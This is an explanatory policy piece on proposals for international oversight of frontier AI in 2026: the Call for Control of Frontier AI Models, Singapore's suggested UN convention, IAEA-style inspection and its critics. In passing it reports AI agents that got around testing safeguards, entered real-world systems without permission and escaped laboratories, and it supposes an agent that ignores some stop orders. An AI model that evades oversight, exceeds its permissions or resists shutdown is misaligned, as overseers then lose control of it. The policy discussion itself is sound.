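The agents in these incidents caused trouble during pre-release testing, which many proposals would make compulsory. Compulsory testing would mean more evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so any rule requiring it should also set conditions for the test environment. One condition could be that a person can cut the agents' network access without relying on the model, and that someone outside the test team has tried doing so.

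### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal with 20 other leaders. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It asks for action from three groups:

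- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

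Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The appeal binds nobody. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that it creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no global testing regime. The appeal also directs its demand for "mandatory" tests at companies, without saying who would compel a company that refuses. The signatories include the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission, who can at least influence binding EU law. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal and has since asked for an AI risk management framework within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework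 within a year* (2026) reports that he would start with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

### Singapore's proposal

Singapore, which also signed the Call, went further on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a treaty usually sets principles and creates institutions, and leaves the details for later agreements. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports that he wants clear limits on what autonomous systems can do and "mechanisms to intervene" when they misbehave. He compared these mechanisms to traffic lights, which drivers in every country understand the same way.

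He also raised the idea of an AI institution with some of the functions of the ITU, which sets technical standards, and of the IAEA, which verifies compliance. Biometric Update interprets this as two jobs for two institutions. In CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he spoke of one possible new institution and did not assign AI standards to the ITU itself.

There is a good case for having one body write a standard and another check that it works. A body that has spent three years negotiating a stop function has a reason to find that it works, and the engineers who write protocols are not necessarily good inspectors. The ITU already has a group working on trust in agents, but it cannot enforce what it produces, according to The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026). Another drawback of waiting for a global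 standard is that it will have to fit around rules companies already follow. The Next Web reports that China has already issued national standards on how agents identify themselves and interact.

In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) argues for an international AI inspector. British and US government institutes already test advanced models, but only under voluntary agreements with the developers, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He argues that because IAEA staff work inside nuclear facilities, countries without a nuclear industry can have confidence in a system they could not have built themselves. He expects AI developers to cooperate because they can cite an evaluation as a credential.

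The nuclear comparison has limits. Inspectors can measure nuclear material and count it again next year, but anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them. Biometric Update points out that nobody can recall weights once they leave the developer's control. An inspector could therefore verify that a laboratory's own stop function works, but could not guarantee that every copy of the model has one.

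### Objections to international rules

Balakrishnan himself named mistrust between states as the fundamental obstacle. Verification would mean letting foreign experts examine technology that governments regard as a strategic advantage. He proposed starting with cooperation that requires less trust, such as comparable test methods and quick cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Comparable tests would be useful even without a treaty, because a buyer in one country could judge an agent by test results from a laboratory in another.

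The United States and China are absent from the Call, which is a more immediate weakness. Most developers of the leading models are in those countries, and the agents in the 2026 incidents all came from American companies. Without US consent, international inspectors could not enter the laboratories where the agents escaped. Britain and France were not among the first signatories either. The EU can still set conditions for companies that sell there, and according to Uuk, it was considering pushing for a global deal after the US midterm elections.

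A long evaluation before each release, which a large company can pay for, might force a start-up to delay or abandon its product. Broad rules could also hold up legitimate security research. Fusco would limit the extra duties to cases where a model has serious cyber capabilities and there is a foreseeable risk that others will be exposed to them. That limit would exempt most small firms, but also the purchasing agent, which can do damage without hacking skills.

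AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects that negotiating a treaty takes years while companies carry on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that the EU and the US could act at once by enforcing existing EU law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that prosecutors can investigate an agent's intrusion without a new treaty. But hacking laws often depend on what a person intended, which is difficult to establish when nobody told the agent to break in. Prosecution also comes after the harm and does not specify how to build a stop mechanism that works.

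By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting negotiations on Singapore's proposed convention. They want countries without large AI companies to have a say in the rules, arguing that these countries are already building AI into public services but have no influence over how developers design or release it. The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support before a global dialogue in May 2027.

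A convention would still have to settle whether one country accepts another's evaluations, and whether an international body can enforce anything itself. Suppose a laboratory in Singapore finds that an agent ignores one stop order in ten. A European regulator could act on that result only if it trusted the laboratory's method. Only a law, a court or a customer's contract could oblige the agent's developer in California to fix the fault.
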